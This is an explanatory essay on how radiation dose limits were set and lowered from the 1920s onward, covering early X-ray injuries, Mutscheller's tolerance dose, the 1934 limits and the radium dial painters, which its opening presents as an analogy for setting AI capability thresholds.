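# Radiation dose limits and their repeated reduction since 1925, with the implications for AI capability thresholds

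## What a radiation limit measures, and how far the limits have fallen

A radiation dose limit is the highest dose of ionizing radiation that rules allow a person to receive in a stated period, usually a year. The limit for workers who handle X-ray machines, radioactive materials or reactors is higher than the limit for the general public. Most countries take their figures from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a body of scientists that an international congress of radiologists created in 1928. The ICRP can only advise, but *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) notes that virtually all national regulations are based on its advice. Its American counterpart, the NCRP, began in 1929 as the Advisory Committee on X-ray and Radium Protection.

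Between 1934 and 1990 the recommended limit for workers fell from roughly 500 millisieverts a year to an average of 20. Companies that build AI systems, and some governments, now set thresholds for a system's abilities or for the amount of computation used to train it. A developer whose system reaches a threshold must add safeguards or stop. Like the radiation limits, these thresholds have to be chosen before anyone has seen the full harm, so it matters how the radiation limits were chosen and whether they proved adequate.

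### What radiation does to a cell

Ionizing radiation has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. It includes X-rays, gamma rays, alpha particles (helium nuclei), beta particles (fast electrons) and neutrons. Its most important target in living tissue is DNA. IEEE's *Radiation Effects* explains that radiation can hit DNA directly or split a nearby water molecule into reactive fragments that then damage the DNA. These fragments do most of the damage because the body is 70 to 85 percent water, according to Radiopaedia's *Biomolecular radiation damage*. The worst injury is a break through both strands of the DNA, after which the cell may die or survive with a mutation.

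Dead cells and mutated cells cause different kinds of harm. If radiation kills enough cells in an organ, the organ stops working properly, and the result is a skin burn, a cataract or a collapse in the blood count. Radiation scientists call these deterministic effects. They appear only above a certain dose and get worse as the dose rises. This threshold is not a completely sharp cutoff, since the ICRP sets it at the dose that injures 1 percent of the people who receive it.

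A mutated cell that survives may do nothing, or it may grow into a cancer years later. A higher dose makes the cancer more likely but not more severe. Effects that follow this pattern are called stochastic. Inherited mutations are also stochastic effects, although Mario Schillaci, reviewing the evidence in Los Alamos Science (1995), reported that nobody had observed them in humans at a statistically significant level.

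The two kinds of harm also respond differently when the same dose arrives slowly. The fullest early account is the National Bureau of Standards' *Permissible Dose From External Sources of Ionizing Radiation*, a 1954 handbook of the American committee's recommendations. A dose of 700 roentgens (a unit explained below) reddens the skin slightly if received in a short time. Spread over a month, the same dose produces no visible change, and it takes about 1,900 roentgens to redden the skin, because the tissue repairs itself between exposures. Gene mutations were the well-established exception, since their number depended on the total dose, almost regardless of how slowly it arrived. Keeping daily doses small therefore protects well against burns, but those doses can still add up to cause a large number of mutations.

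Latency is the delay between an exposure and the harm it causes. Reddening of the skin peaks about three weeks after a single heavy dose. Leukemia takes several years to appear, and solid tumors take decades. The National Bureau of Standards said that smaller doses generally take longer to show their effects, and that at ordinary occupational doses the delay might be 25 years or more. A committee that set a limit in 1934 therefore could not expect to see its full results before about 1960.

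### The units

The old limits are hard to interpret partly because the units changed along with the numbers, and the units do not all measure the same thing.

- The roentgen (R), adopted in 1928, measures how much electric charge X-rays or gamma rays set free in air. One roentgen frees one electrostatic unit of charge, of either sign, in 0.001293 grams of air, which is about a cubic centimeter. For comparison, 600 to 700 roentgens in one sitting turns the skin red, much as a sunburn does.
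- The rem measures dose to the body, weighted for biological effect. It starts from the rad, which is 100 ergs of energy absorbed in each gram of tissue, and multiplies it by a factor for the type of radiation. For X-rays the factor is 1. For alpha particles, which do their damage in a short dense track, American experts chose 10 in 1948, and a conference with their British and Canadian colleagues raised it to 20 the next year. An average person collects one rem from natural sources in about four years.
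- The sievert (Sv) is the modern replacement for the rem and equals 100 of them. It is a large unit, a little over five 80-year lifetimes of natural radiation, so limits normally appear in thousandths of a sievert, or millisieverts (mSv). One millisievert is about five months of natural radiation.
- The curie measures a radioactive source, not a dose. It is 37 billion atomic disintegrations a second, roughly the activity of one gram of radium. A household smoke detector of the ionization type contains about a millionth of a curie, or one microcurie.

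The comparisons with natural radiation use a worldwide average of 2.38 mSv a year, a 1993 United Nations estimate reproduced in Los Alamos Science. Radon gas accounts for 1.30 mSv of that, gamma rays from the ground for 0.46, cosmic rays for 0.39, and radioactive atoms inside the body, mainly potassium, for 0.23. The total commonly varies by a factor of two from place to place, and occasionally by a factor of ten.

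Dose means energy per gram, so a single finger and a whole body can receive the same dose, although irradiating the whole body is far more dangerous. Modern limits account for this by using "effective dose", which is calculated by multiplying the dose to each organ by that organ's share of the total risk and adding up the results. The limits of the 1930s did not include this adjustment.

### Two curves

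A dose-response curve plots added risk against radiation dose. On a threshold curve, the added risk stays at zero up to some dose and then climbs. Researchers generally agree that radiation burns and cataracts roughly follow this pattern. The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is a straight line from the origin, so half the dose carries half the added risk, and any dose above zero carries some risk.

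For cancer, the choice of curve makes a large practical difference. In 2007 the ICRP put the combined harm from cancer and heritable disease at about 5 percent per sievert. On the straight line, 100 mSv adds about 0.5 percentage points to a person's risk, 10 mSv adds 0.05 and 1 mSv adds 0.005, or one chance in 20,000. With a threshold a little above 100 mSv, all three increases would be zero.

Settling the matter by counting cancers would take a very large group of people. Schillaci considered a group of 1,000 Americans, of whom about 200 would die of cancer without any added radiation. Chance alone would move that number between about 172 and 228 in 95 groups out of 100. If each person received 100 mSv, the straight line would predict five extra deaths, treating the 5 percent per sievert as if it were all fatal cancer. That is too few to distinguish from chance variation. With 10,000 people,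 it predicts 50 extra deaths against a chance variation of about 90 either way. The predicted excess (500) clearly exceeds the variation (about 280) only with something like 100,000 people, and that assumes a comparison group identical in smoking, age and everything else that affects cancer.

At low doses, LNT has been more an assumption than a measurement. Schillaci described it as the conventional choice, which people in the field considered prudently conservative. The ICRP keeps the linear assumption for radiation protection but warns against the popular practice of multiplying a trivial dose by a huge population to estimate deaths.

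What a limit means depends on whether the committee that set it assumed a threshold, a dose below which radiation does no harm. If there is a threshold, the committee can set the limit below it and call the limit safe. If there is none, every limit leaves some risk, and the committee has to decide how much is acceptable. The terms changed with the assumption. The "tolerance dose" of the 1930s was a dose that the body supposedly bore without harm. Its successor, the "maximum permissible dose", did not imply zero risk. The NCRP adopted that term in 1954, according to the National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*. The current term is "dose limit".

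### The limits on one scale

The table converts the main whole-body limits to millisieverts a year.

| Date | Source of the limit | Applies to | Limit as written | Approximate mSv a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1934 | ICRP | Workers | 0.2 R a day, or 1 R a week | 500 |
| 1930s | United States | Workers | 0.1 R a day | 250 |
| 1950 | ICRP | Workers | 0.3 R a week to the blood-forming organs | 150 |
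| 1958 | ICRP and NCRP | Workers | 5 rem a year, averaged over a career | 50 |
| 1990 | ICRP | Workers | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, at most 50 in any one year | 20 |
| About 1960 | United States | Public | 0.5 rem a year | 5 |
| 1990 | ICRP | Public | 1 mSv a year | 1 |

The conversion treats one roentgen to the whole body as 10 mSv and assumes a working year of 50 five-day weeks. Assuming six-day weeks would raise the converted figure for the American limit of the 1930s to 300 mSv, so the later reduction to 150 mSv would be exactly half. That is consistent with the National Bureau of Standards' description of the American committee's 1948 decision as a cut "by a factor of about 2".

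The 1934 limit allowed a worker about 210 times the average yearly dose from natural radiation, and the 1990 limit allows about eight times that average. The present limit for the public is less than half the average natural dose.

The table's early rows need more caution than the later ones. The 1934 recommendation did not specify whether to measure the dose in open air or on the skin, where it is higher because the body scatters some of the radiation back toward its surface. The National Bureau of Standards gave the example of an X-ray beam that delivers 200 roentgens in ten minutes at a certain point in empty air. A patient's skin at that point might receive 220 roentgens, or perhaps 300, in the same time. The British read the 1934 limit as a skin dose and the Americans read it as an air dose, so the American figure of 0.1 R in air was much closer to the British 0.2 R on the skin than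 it looks. The Bureau called the true difference "quite small and indeed irrelevant". Most of the drop from 500 to 250 in the table therefore comes from the different ways of measuring the dose.

The next step has a similar problem. The 150 mSv of 1950 is a dose to the blood-forming organs, which lie deeper in the body and receive less than the skin does from ordinary X-rays. For the skin, the American committee chose a limit of 0.6 R a week, which the ICRP accepted in 1953. Measured at the skin, the international limit therefore fell from 1 R a week to 0.6, a cut of 40 percent rather than the 70 percent implied by the table. The modern figures are effective doses, which differ from both skin and organ doses. On paper, the overall fall from 500 to 20 mSv is a factor of 25. Measured consistently, it was probably smaller, at least for the X-rays that most early workers used, but still large.

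The table also leaves out limits for single parts of the body, some of which are much higher than the whole-body limit and have changed much less. The American committee allowed the hands 1.5 R a week, or about 750 mSv a year on the same conversion. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, part of the commission's online reference work, now gives 500 mSv a year for the hands and feet, and the same for any square centimeter of a worker's skin. The present limit for the lens of the eye is the same as for the whole body, an average of 20 mSv a year. A worker who declares a pregnancy has a further limit of about 1 mSv to the fetus for the rest of the term.

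Modern limits exclude natural background radiation and the doses patients receive from their own medical care. The ICRP also asks that doses be kept as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) below the limit, so employers may not freely expose workers up to it. The American handbook of 1954 already recommended "the lowest practicable level in all cases".

The table also omits the limit for radium inside the body, because that limit does not convert neatly into a whole-body dose per year. Radium lodges in bone and irradiates it for the rest of a person's life, so the limit was set as a body burden, the quantity present in the body at any time, in microcuries.

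## 1895 to 1937: from burned hands to the first tolerance dose

The German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895. Doctors began using them within weeks, and injuries followed within months. Thomas Edison and Nikola Tesla both noted damage to eyes and skin in 1896, and by July a severe case of X-ray dermatitis had appeared in print. Edison's assistant Clarence Dally developed burns so bad that surgeons amputated his arm, and he died in 1904, according to Lambert's *Radiation*, a history written for the European Environment Agency. In 1902 the German physician Frieben described a skin cancer on the hand of an X-ray worker. By 1903 animal experiments had shown that X-rays could cause cancer, and that the skin, blood-forming organs and reproductive organs were the most vulnerable parts of the body.

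Advice on protection came just as early. In 1896 Wolfram Fuchs, an X-ray operator in Chicago, told his colleagues to keep exposures as short as possible, stand at least 12 inches from the tube and coat their skin with Vaseline. The Vaseline would have given almost no protection, but the other two rules are still basic to radiation protection. The dose from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so an operator who moved from 12 inches to 24 inches away cut his dose by about three quarters.

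Operators went on putting their hands in the beam to test the rays. Early X-ray tubes contained a little gas, and their output drifted as the gas pressure changed, so before taking a picture the operator needed to know how penetrating the rays were, a property called hardness. The quick way to check was to hold a hand between the tube and a fluorescent screen and see how clearly the bones showed. In 1903 the German radiologist Albers-Schönberg was still warning that this was dangerous. Meinhold's *The Evolution of Radiation Protection* notes that in 1915 British guidance again had to tell doctors not to do it.

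Fluoroscopists, doctors who watch a live X-ray image on a screen, received 0.6 to 6 R a minute to their hands, according to later estimates. At the highest rate, their hands would reach an erythema dose of 600 R in 100 minutes. But the same total built up at a few minutes a day might cause no visible reaction.

### Why the warnings had little effect

William Rollins, a Boston dentist who had also trained in medicine at Harvard, was the most persistent early critic. Lambert credits him with more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904, in which he urged doctors to use the smallest exposure needed and showed them how to shield a tube and narrow its beam. He reported in 1901 that X-rays could kill guinea pigs. His other animal experiments suggested that X-rays could damage the fetus, and he warned against X-raying pregnant women to measure the pelvis, a warning that doctors largely ignored until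 the 1950s.

Part of the trouble was that X-rays were so useful. They showed fractures without surgery, and the injuries they caused suggested that they might destroy tumors as well as healthy skin. A woman in Chicago received X-ray treatment for breast cancer in 1896. Many doctors also assumed that something they could not see or feel could not hurt them.

Some doctors blamed the burns on static electricity from the high-voltage equipment. Others thought that certain people were unusually sensitive, and a few denied that X-rays had any effect on the body. The physicist Elihu Thomson had already tested that last idea in 1896 by holding the little finger of his left hand in the beam over several days. He severely damaged the finger and published a warning.

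The sensitivity theory was harder to dismiss, since some operators burned and others doing apparently the same work did not. Nobody could measure the dose each operator had received, so nobody could tell whether those who burned were more sensitive or had received more radiation. Burns were also easy to blame on something else, because they appeared after a delay and could peak three weeks after the exposure.

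These doubts persisted in 1931, when Hermann Wintz, who directed a radiological institute at Erlangen in Germany, surveyed the evidence in the League of Nations' *Protective Measures against Dangers resulting from the Use of Radium*. He accepted that radiation had injured and killed many early workers, but he blamed the severe hand lesions of earlier years partly on developing chemicals, disinfectants and the bad air of small X-ray rooms. He thought some national regulations overestimated the direct danger from the rays.

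Until 1928 there was no agreed unit of radiation dose, so doctors in different cities could not compare exposures, say how much radiation had caused an injury, or write a limit that another laboratory could check. Rollins instead placed a photographic plate outside the tube's housing and judged the shielding adequate if the plate did not fog within seven minutes. Later writers have converted his test to about 10 R a day, fifty times the international limit of 1934. His threshold depended on the plate's sensitivity and was unrelated to how much radiation a body could tolerate.

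The other substitute for a unit was the skin. An erythema dose was the amount of radiation that reddened it, and doctors who treated patients with X-rays stated their doses as fractions of that amount. The measure was unreliable because the result varied with the patient's age and complexion, the hardness of the rays, how many days the doctor waited before looking, and how well he saw colors. Doctors also differed on how red the skin had to be.

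### Rules without a dose, 1913 to 1928

The first organized rules came from the profession. The German Roentgen Society issued guidelines in 1913, citing the deaths of radiologists, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996). British recommendations followed in 1915, calling for a qualified doctor to supervise the work, tubes to be enclosed and users to test manufacturers' shields. Some early X-ray pictures had taken more than an hour, but in 1913 the American engineer William Coolidge introduced a tube with a heated cathode, which was much steadier than the gas tubes and made shorter exposures possible.

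The First World War then spread X-ray machines widely. In March 1921 the British radiologist Ironside Bruce died of a disease his colleagues attributed to radiation, and newspapers began asking whether hospitals shielded their tubes properly. The Roentgen Society responded by complaining about lurid journalism. That year a new British X-Ray and Radium Protection Committee issued detailed rules, which added radium and working conditions to the advice of 1915.

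Lauriston Taylor, the physicist who organized the American protection committee, wrote in the National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964* (1981) that radiologists' turn toward measurement and control in the mid-1920s was "almost an act of desperation". They thought they might have to give up X-rays altogether if they could not control the danger to themselves and their staff.

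In July 1928 an international congress of radiologists in Stockholm adopted the British rules in general form. The text, reprinted in the Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray and Radium Protection* (1929), is a list of working conditions:

- Full-time staff should work at most seven hours a day and five days a week, with at least a month's holiday a year. They should spend their days off outdoors as much as possible.
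- Tubes should have shielding equivalent to 1 mm of lead at 75 kilovolts, rising to 5 mm at 225 kilovolts.
- X-ray rooms should have windows, light-colored walls and fresh air at least ten times an hour, and should not be below ground level.
- A person with well-rested eyes, standing in the dark at the operator's position, should not be able to see an appreciable glow on a fluorescent screen.
- Hospitals should give radium work that people could learn quickly to temporary staff, for no more than six months at a time.

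No item in the list specifies a dose. The fluorescent screen test comes closest, and like Rollins's plate it depends on what a detector can register. The rule about temporary staff lowers each person's dose by spreading the exposure among more people, without lowering the total.

The same congress had only just adopted the roentgen, so few hospitals could have checked doses against a limit if the rules had contained one, though they could check the thickness of a lead sheet or the length of a shift. The congress still stated that adequate protection and suitable working conditions could avoid the dangers of overexposure. It listed injuries to the superficial tissues, derangements of the internal organs and changes in the blood, but did not mention cancer by name.

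By a later estimate, staff working under such rules received about 1,000 mSv a year, twice the 1934 limit and fifty times the average allowed now. Doses must have varied widely between hospitals. Wintz cited measurements from clinics in Cleveland and New York of at most 24 R a year, or roughly 240 mSv.

### Mutscheller's calculation

By then the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller had already proposed a limit, which he called a tolerance dose. He presented it to the American Roentgen Ray Society in September 1924, in a paper published the next year as "Physical Standards of Protection Against Roentgen Ray Dangers". Engineers needed to know how much radiation could be allowed through a lead screen before they could work out how thick to make it, and Mutscheller set out to supply that figure.

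He went about it as follows.

1. He chose several X-ray departments with good shielding. League of Nations describes them as "several typically good installations" and gives neither a count of the operators nor the length of their service.
2. He estimated what the staff received. He calculated this from the current and voltage of the tube, the filter in the beam, the operator's distance and the hours of exposure, and expressed the result as a fraction of an erythema dose.
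3. He looked for injuries and saw none.
4. He concluded that staff could safely receive one hundredth of an erythema dose a month.

Accounts differ about what happened between the third step and the fourth. In most later American histories, the operators were receiving about a tenth of an erythema dose a month, and Mutscheller divided that by ten as a safety factor. Wintz, writing six years after the paper, said the staff had been receiving one hundredth of an erythema dose all along and did not mention a factor of ten.

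Both accounts give the same final figure, but the difference between them matters a good deal. In the first, Mutscheller had seen people apparently tolerate ten times his limit. In the second, he took the dose at well-run hospitals and declared it safe, with no margin.

Mutscheller's paper came before the roentgen, so others had to convert its result. An earlier survey of German clinics had found an average erythema dose of about 600 R. One hundredth of that dose per month is 6 R, or 0.2 R a day over 30 days. Meinhold offers this calculation as the origin of the international limit.

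Dividing the monthly dose by 30 calendar days and then applying the result to working days cut the yearly total by about 30 percent, without any new evidence about harm. Six roentgens a month is 72 R a year, or about 700 mSv, while 0.2 R on each of 250 working days is 50 R, or 500 mSv.

A larger problem with using the erythema dose as a starting point is that it reddens skin only when delivered in one sitting. At Mutscheller's limit, the same amount would take 100 months, more than eight years, to accumulate, and the skin would never redden. Wintz pointed this out and estimated that slow delivery alone reduced the effect on the skin about tenfold. He said that staff could receive ten times Mutscheller's rate without any reddening or change of color.

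Skin was also the wrong organ to monitor. Wintz reported that poorly protected operators, who had received perhaps a hundred times Mutscheller's dose, had changes in their blood while their skin looked normal. Skin damage appeared after years of still higher doses and sometimes became cancer. The erythema dose therefore served only as a unit of measurement, and the evidence for the limit was that staff at some good hospitals looked well.

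### Sievert and the other estimates

In the same year, the Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert, after whom the modern unit is named, proposed a limit of 0.10 of an erythema dose a year. Mutscheller's limit came to 0.12. In roentgens, the two limits are 60 and 72 a year, which looks like close agreement between two people working on different continents.

Sievert's result was weaker support for Mutscheller's than it looks, because both used much the same approach and measured against the same loosely defined reddening of the skin. Two such surveys can confirm that well-shielded hospitals in different places gave their staff similar doses and that the staff had no obvious injuries. But both would miss delayed harm. If radiation at that level caused cancers 25 years later, the results of two surveys in the 1920s would still have matched.

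Other researchers' estimates of the tolerance dose varied about a hundredfold. Wintz collected them in 1931, and they ranged from about 0.04 R to more than 4 R per eight-hour day. At the low end, Schechtmann wanted no more than 1 R a month, because the X-rays also ionized the air that staff breathed. At the high end, Barclay and Cox described a person who had received 0.007 of an erythema dose a day, about 4.2 R, for six years without apparent harm. Several German and Dutch estimates were close to Mutscheller's. One American radiologist who worked without a lead apron was absorbing about 5 R an hour, and investigators found no change in his blood.

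Wintz believed from his own experience that nearly 3 R a day was safe, but he recommended a tenth of that because he thought a general standard should be cautious. This limit, a hundred-thousandth of a roentgen a second, was the same as Mutscheller's after rounding.

Wintz was much less sure that any dose was harmless. Doctors who treated tumors already used "tolerance dose" to mean the most radiation that healthy tissue could take without visible damage, but he wrote that even half that dose left tissue less resistant to later injury. He also suspected that very small doses stimulated cells. A truly harmless dose would have no effect at all, not even stimulation, and he thought it impossible to determine one exactly. He settled for calling a dose harmless if doctors could find no change in the body with the methods they had.

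He also had reasons to be optimistic. In his clinic, an erythema dose split into five daily parts had about 35 percent less effect than the same dose given in one sitting. He and his colleagues had also irradiated the same patch of skin on mice with 6 to 60 R a day for a long time and seen no reaction. He took this to mean that cells get used to small doses, as people can to some poisons. He was right about skin, but he had no comparable evidence about cancer.

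### 0.2 roentgens a day, or 0.1

The international committee that later became the ICRP adopted its first numerical limit in July 1934, at a congress in Zurich. The committee wrote that the available evidence "appears to suggest" that "a person in normal health can tolerate" about 0.2 R of X-rays a day under satisfactory working conditions. It equated this with a hundred-thousandth of a roentgen a second over a seven-hour day, the rate Wintz had recommended in 1931. It repeated the 0.2 R figure in 1937.

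The American limit of 0.1 R a day dates from 1934 at the latest. The American committee's *Radium Protection for Amounts up to 300 Milligrams*, issued by the Bureau of Standards and dated March 17, 1934, gives a safe whole-body dose of "1/10 r per day for hard X-rays". Histories disagree about when the limit began, and the Institute of Medicine dates it to 1936 and describes it as a reduction of the international limit. But the Americans cannot have been reducing the international figure, because their own appeared about four months before the Zurich congress.

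The later date comes from the committee's X-ray handbook, the National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Protection*, which came out on July 24, 1936, and called 0.1 R a day the "tolerance dose". In 1934 the number had appeared in a note to a handbook about radium, where a reader interested in X-rays might not look. The 1936 handbook gave designers this dose as the limit for radiation passing through the lead jacket of a high-voltage tube to the operator's usual position. In the same section, the committee admitted that it lacked exact information about protection at those voltages.

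Meinhold reports that Taylor proposed 0.1 R, half the international figure, because of the uncertainty. Gioacchino Failla, a physicist at Memorial Hospital in New York, agreed, but said that people handling radium would need an allowance of 5 R a day for their fingers. The American committee accepted both numbers. Taylor's figure was less cautious than it looks next to the international one, because it was an air dose.

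The 1934 committee had eleven members, mostly physicists and doctors from the radiological societies. Two, including Coolidge, represented the makers of X-ray equipment. The committee did not present the limit as a firm boundary, and the note in the radium handbook warned readers not to rely too much on the figures because radium doses were hard to calculate.

The rest of the handbook also allowed for something going wrong. Employers were to tell new technicians "very definitely" about the dangers and not to promise them permanent work. Technicians were to have at least six weeks' vacation a year and a monthly blood count. If a white cell count fell below 4,000 and a repeat test confirmed it, the technician was to have a full examination and the employer was to investigate the working conditions. The committee added that a normal count should not be taken as proof of safety, which was a more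 cautious reading of blood tests than some of the investigators behind the limit had made.

### What anyone could have detected by 1934

The committees had good evidence that workers who stayed within the limits would avoid burns and would not lose their hands. A worker at the international limit received about 5 R a month, while reddening the skin over that period took 1,900 R, nearly 400 times as much. Even the American allowance for fingers, about 125 R a month, was roughly a fifteenth of the dose that reddens skin.

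The surveys were too small to detect rarer injuries. Suppose an investigator examines 30 operators and finds all of them healthy. If the true injury rate were 10 percent, he would still see no injuries about 4 times in 100, so he can rule out only rates much above 10 percent. He would also miss anyone who had fallen ill and left the job, and if he visited only good installations, he would learn nothing about the others.

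No survey, however large, could have measured the cancer risk, because cancer takes so long to appear. The steady, well-shielded equipment that Mutscheller studied depended largely on the Coolidge tube of 1913, so few of the operators could have worked under those conditions for much more than ten years. At the ICRP's 5 percent per sievert, an operator who received 500 mSv a year for ten years would have an added lifetime cancer risk of roughly 25 percentage points. The real figure might be lower, because a dose measured at the skin overstates the dose to deeper organs. Even a 25-point increase would have been almost undetectable in 1924, when most of the tumors were still decades away.

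The experts knew that radiation caused cancer. Lambert argues that they showed no sign of realizing the cancer could appear after a long delay. That goes a little too far, since Wintz described skin cancers that appeared after years of exposure. By 1934 the British authors Colwell and Russ had counted more than 200 radiologists who had died of malignant diseases attributed to radiation.

Nobody knew what dose any of those 200 had received. Most had worked when tubes had little shielding and no unit of dose existed, and Wintz said it was now impossible to reconstruct what the injured workers of earlier years had absorbed. This made it easy to attribute the deaths to exposures far above the new limits. That may well have been correct for many of them, but nobody could check whether some of the workers had received doses closer to 0.2 R a day.

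## 1917 to the 1990s: the radium dial painters and a limit that was not lowered

The limit for radium inside the body came largely from studying people who were already sick, whereas the X-ray limits of the 1930s came from surveys of hospital staff who looked healthy and whose individual doses nobody had measured. In 1941 an American committee set the radium limit at 0.1 microcurie, about a tenth of the radioactivity in a household smoke detector, after comparing the amounts of radium in the bodies of injured and uninjured people. Later committees cut the X-ray limits several times but did not change the radium limit.

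### Radium as a tonic

Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium in 1898, and companies were soon selling it as a medicine. The largest American producer, the Standard Chemical Company of Pittsburgh, ran a laboratory to study medical uses and in 1913 founded a journal, *Radium*, where doctors could publish their results. The laboratory's director, Frederick Proescher, injected 34 people with radium. He reported that patients tolerated as much as 1,000 microcuries well and estimated the fatal dose at 60,000. Argonne National Laboratory, which later ran the main study of people with radium in their bodies, estimated that a woman injected with 1,000 microcuries had a 30 to 50 percent chance of developing a bone or head cancer.

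Doctors had some reason to think small amounts were harmless. They knew that strong radium sources caused burns and anemia, and staff at the Bureau of Standards handled such sources with forceps and lead screens. But those sources held thousandths of a gram or more, while a bottle of radium tonic held about two millionths of a gram. People who drank it did not fall ill soon afterwards, and the cancers took 5 to 63 years to appear. The American Medical Association approved radium solutions for internal use in 1914 and did not withdraw its approval until 1932, according to *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2021).

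Many of the doctors who prescribed radium also took it. Findley John, who treated hundreds of patients in the Midwest, was still alive at 82 after absorbing an estimated 711 microcuries. Argonne's researchers eventually located 29 of his patients, six of whom had developed the kinds of cancer that radium causes. The proportion among all his patients was probably lower, because some of the 29 came to the researchers' attention through their symptoms. Still, a doctor who judged radium by his own health could easily have missed the danger.

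The best-known tonic was Radithor, which William Bailey's company in New Jersey sold for a dollar a bottle. The company sold about 400,000 bottles between 1925 and 1930. Eben Byers, a wealthy Pittsburgh businessman and sportsman, drank about 1,400 bottles over several years. He probably drank more, since a later examination of his remains suggested that he had swallowed about 5,000 microcuries. He died in 1932 with a decayed jaw, a brain abscess, anemia and pneumonia, and his death ended the market for Radithor.

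### From the brush to the bone

Luminous paint was a mixture of zinc sulfide and a trace of radium, whose alpha particles made the zinc sulfide glow. The First World War created a large demand for instruments that soldiers and sailors could read in the dark. The company later known as the U.S. Radium Corporation moved to a larger plant in Orange, New Jersey, in 1917. At its peak, it employed as many as 250 young women there as dial painters, some only 15 years old. To paint the tiny numerals on a watch, they shaped the brush to a fine point with their lips.

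Frederick Flinn, a professor of industrial hygiene at Columbia University, estimated how much paint the dial painters swallowed. At a factory where painters pointed their brushes with a cloth, he collected the cloths for a week and measured the paint on them. The paint came to half a gram a day for each painter. That much paint contained 2.5 microcuries of radium by one estimate of its strength and 13 to 17 by another.

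In the 1960s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) fed imitation dial paint to elderly volunteers and found that the gut absorbs about a fifth of the paint's radium. A painter who shaped her brush with her lips might therefore have absorbed between 0.5 and 3.4 microcuries a day. At those rates, she would have absorbed 100 microcuries, the smallest amount that Argonne linked to a bone cancer, in about 30 to 200 working days.

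Radium belongs to the same chemical family as calcium, and the body treats the two similarly. *Radium Dial Workers* (Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues, 2021) describes where the radium goes. The body excretes about a third of the radium that leaves the blood, mostly through the colon. Soft tissues take up a good deal but lose most of it within days, and bone soon holds most of what remains. An adult's bones typically contain 20 to 40 percent of an injected dose after one day, 6 to 12 percent after a month and 2 to 4 percent after a year. Some of this radium becomes locked into the bone crystals and stays until the body rebuilds that piece of bone.

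Argonne's scientists worked out the long-term loss from patients at an Illinois state hospital, who had received known injections of radium in the early 1930s as a treatment for mental illness. In 1955 they published a formula for the fraction left after *t* days:

fraction left = 0.54 × *t*^(−0.52)

This gives 2.5 percent after one year and about 0.5 percent after twenty. The amount a person originally absorbed was therefore many times larger than the amount measurable decades later. The 1941 limit applies to the amount in the body, while most later cancer figures refer to the amount originally absorbed.

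### How the harm came to light

The dial painters' first signs of illness appeared in the mouth. In January 1923 Martin Szamatolski, a chemist advising the New Jersey labor department, suggested in writing that radium was making dial painters ill. The following year Theodor Blum, a dentist, published the case of a painter whose jawbone was infected and dying, and called the condition "radium jaw". One of the women he saw was Grace Fryer, who had worked at the Orange plant from 1917 to 1920 before leaving for another job.

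Harrison Martland, the county's chief medical examiner, produced the most convincing evidence. In June 1925 the company's chemist, Edwin Leman, died of aplastic anemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, and Martland found radium in several of his organs. Martland then tested a living dial painter, Sarah Maillefer, by holding an electroscope, which detects electric charge set free by radiation, 18 inches above her chest. He also tested her breath for radon, a gas that forms when radium in the bones decays, some of which leaves through the lungs. When she died a few days later, he burned samples of her bone to ash and measured the radium in them.

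By 1929 Martland and a colleague had found bone sarcoma, a rare cancer, in two of 15 women whose deaths they blamed on radium. They argued that this was too many to be a coincidence. Two years later he counted five bone sarcomas among 18 dead workers from the Orange plant.

He got some things wrong. In 1925 he thought that specks of paint on the gums and teeth caused the jaw disease, and that radium collected in the spleen and liver as well as the bones. Some of the early anemia deaths may also have had another cause. Researchers who exhumed one of his 18 cases in 1969 found almost no radium. Swen Kjaer, a federal labor investigator, had suggested that gamma rays from the radium laboratory in the same plant might be responsible, but no surviving records would let anyone estimate that dose.

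### What the company knew

Before about 1924, experts did not understand the danger of swallowing radium. Federal doctors spent 18 months in 1922 and 1923 studying the Bureau of Standards staff who handled it. They looked for changes in the blood and measured external radiation. They suspected damage to the marrow, but did not realize that the body deposits radium in the bones as it does calcium.

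There is little evidence that the company knew much more at that stage. One painter later recalled that in 1918 Sabin von Sochocky, who had invented the paint and helped found the company, told her not to put the brush in her mouth because it would make her sick. In 1919 the company gave the painters cloths for shaping their brushes, but took them away because the cloths wasted paint. Martinez and colleagues take both stories from Kate Moore's history of the painters. The first story suggests that von Sochocky, who died of radium poisoning in 1928, was worried, but not that he expected anything as serious as bone disease.

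The company had much less excuse from June 1924. It had hired Cecil and Katherine Drinker and W. B. Castle of Harvard to inspect the plant, and they reported that radium was the likely cause of the illnesses. The company asked them to delay publication because of litigation, but their paper came out in 1925 over its objections. The company said it had told painters in 1924 to stop putting brushes in their mouths, but about 100 other firms were buying luminous paint, and their workers needed the warning too. In 1925 the Radium Dial Company in Illinois told Kjaer that it was practically impossible to stop painters from using their lips.

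The company had also turned to Flinn, who began investigating in March 1925. In 1926 he published a paper concluding that dial painting posed no industrial hazard, although he mentioned five Orange painters who had died of undetermined causes. He changed his mind after examining a painter in Connecticut who had broken her thigh bone when she tripped, without falling. Measurements indicated about 100 microcuries of radium in her body. By 1928 he accepted that radioactive material was to blame.

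Fryer and four other former painters sued the company in 1927. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who had worked for both the Bureau of Standards and the company, tested their breath and found that it discharged her electroscope at least twice as fast as normal. The company's lawyer argued that the amount was insignificant, and three experts acting for the company examined the women in April 1928 and found no radium. The company settled in June, paying substantial sums without admitting liability. That November, two of the same experts repeated the test with help from Gioacchino Failla, the New York physicist who later supported the American X-ray limit. He found that all five women were radioactive.

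Two weeks after the settlement, the company's president wrote to New York City's health commissioner about the "so-called disease". He said the company had kindly hired people unfit for other work, and complained that the public now blamed all their ailments on radium. He did not mention Martland. He also claimed that the statute of limitations gave the company a strong legal defense. When a disease takes years to appear, this deadline for lawsuits can pass before the victim knows she is ill.

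### The 27 people behind the 1941 limit

A federal survey published in 1929 found 23 deaths from radiation across the radium industry and another 19 people who were ill. By then most plants had banned lip-pointing, and radium intakes had fallen sharply since 1926. Military orders around 1940 brought many new painters into the industry, so the companies and other organizations involved asked the Bureau of Standards for safety rules.

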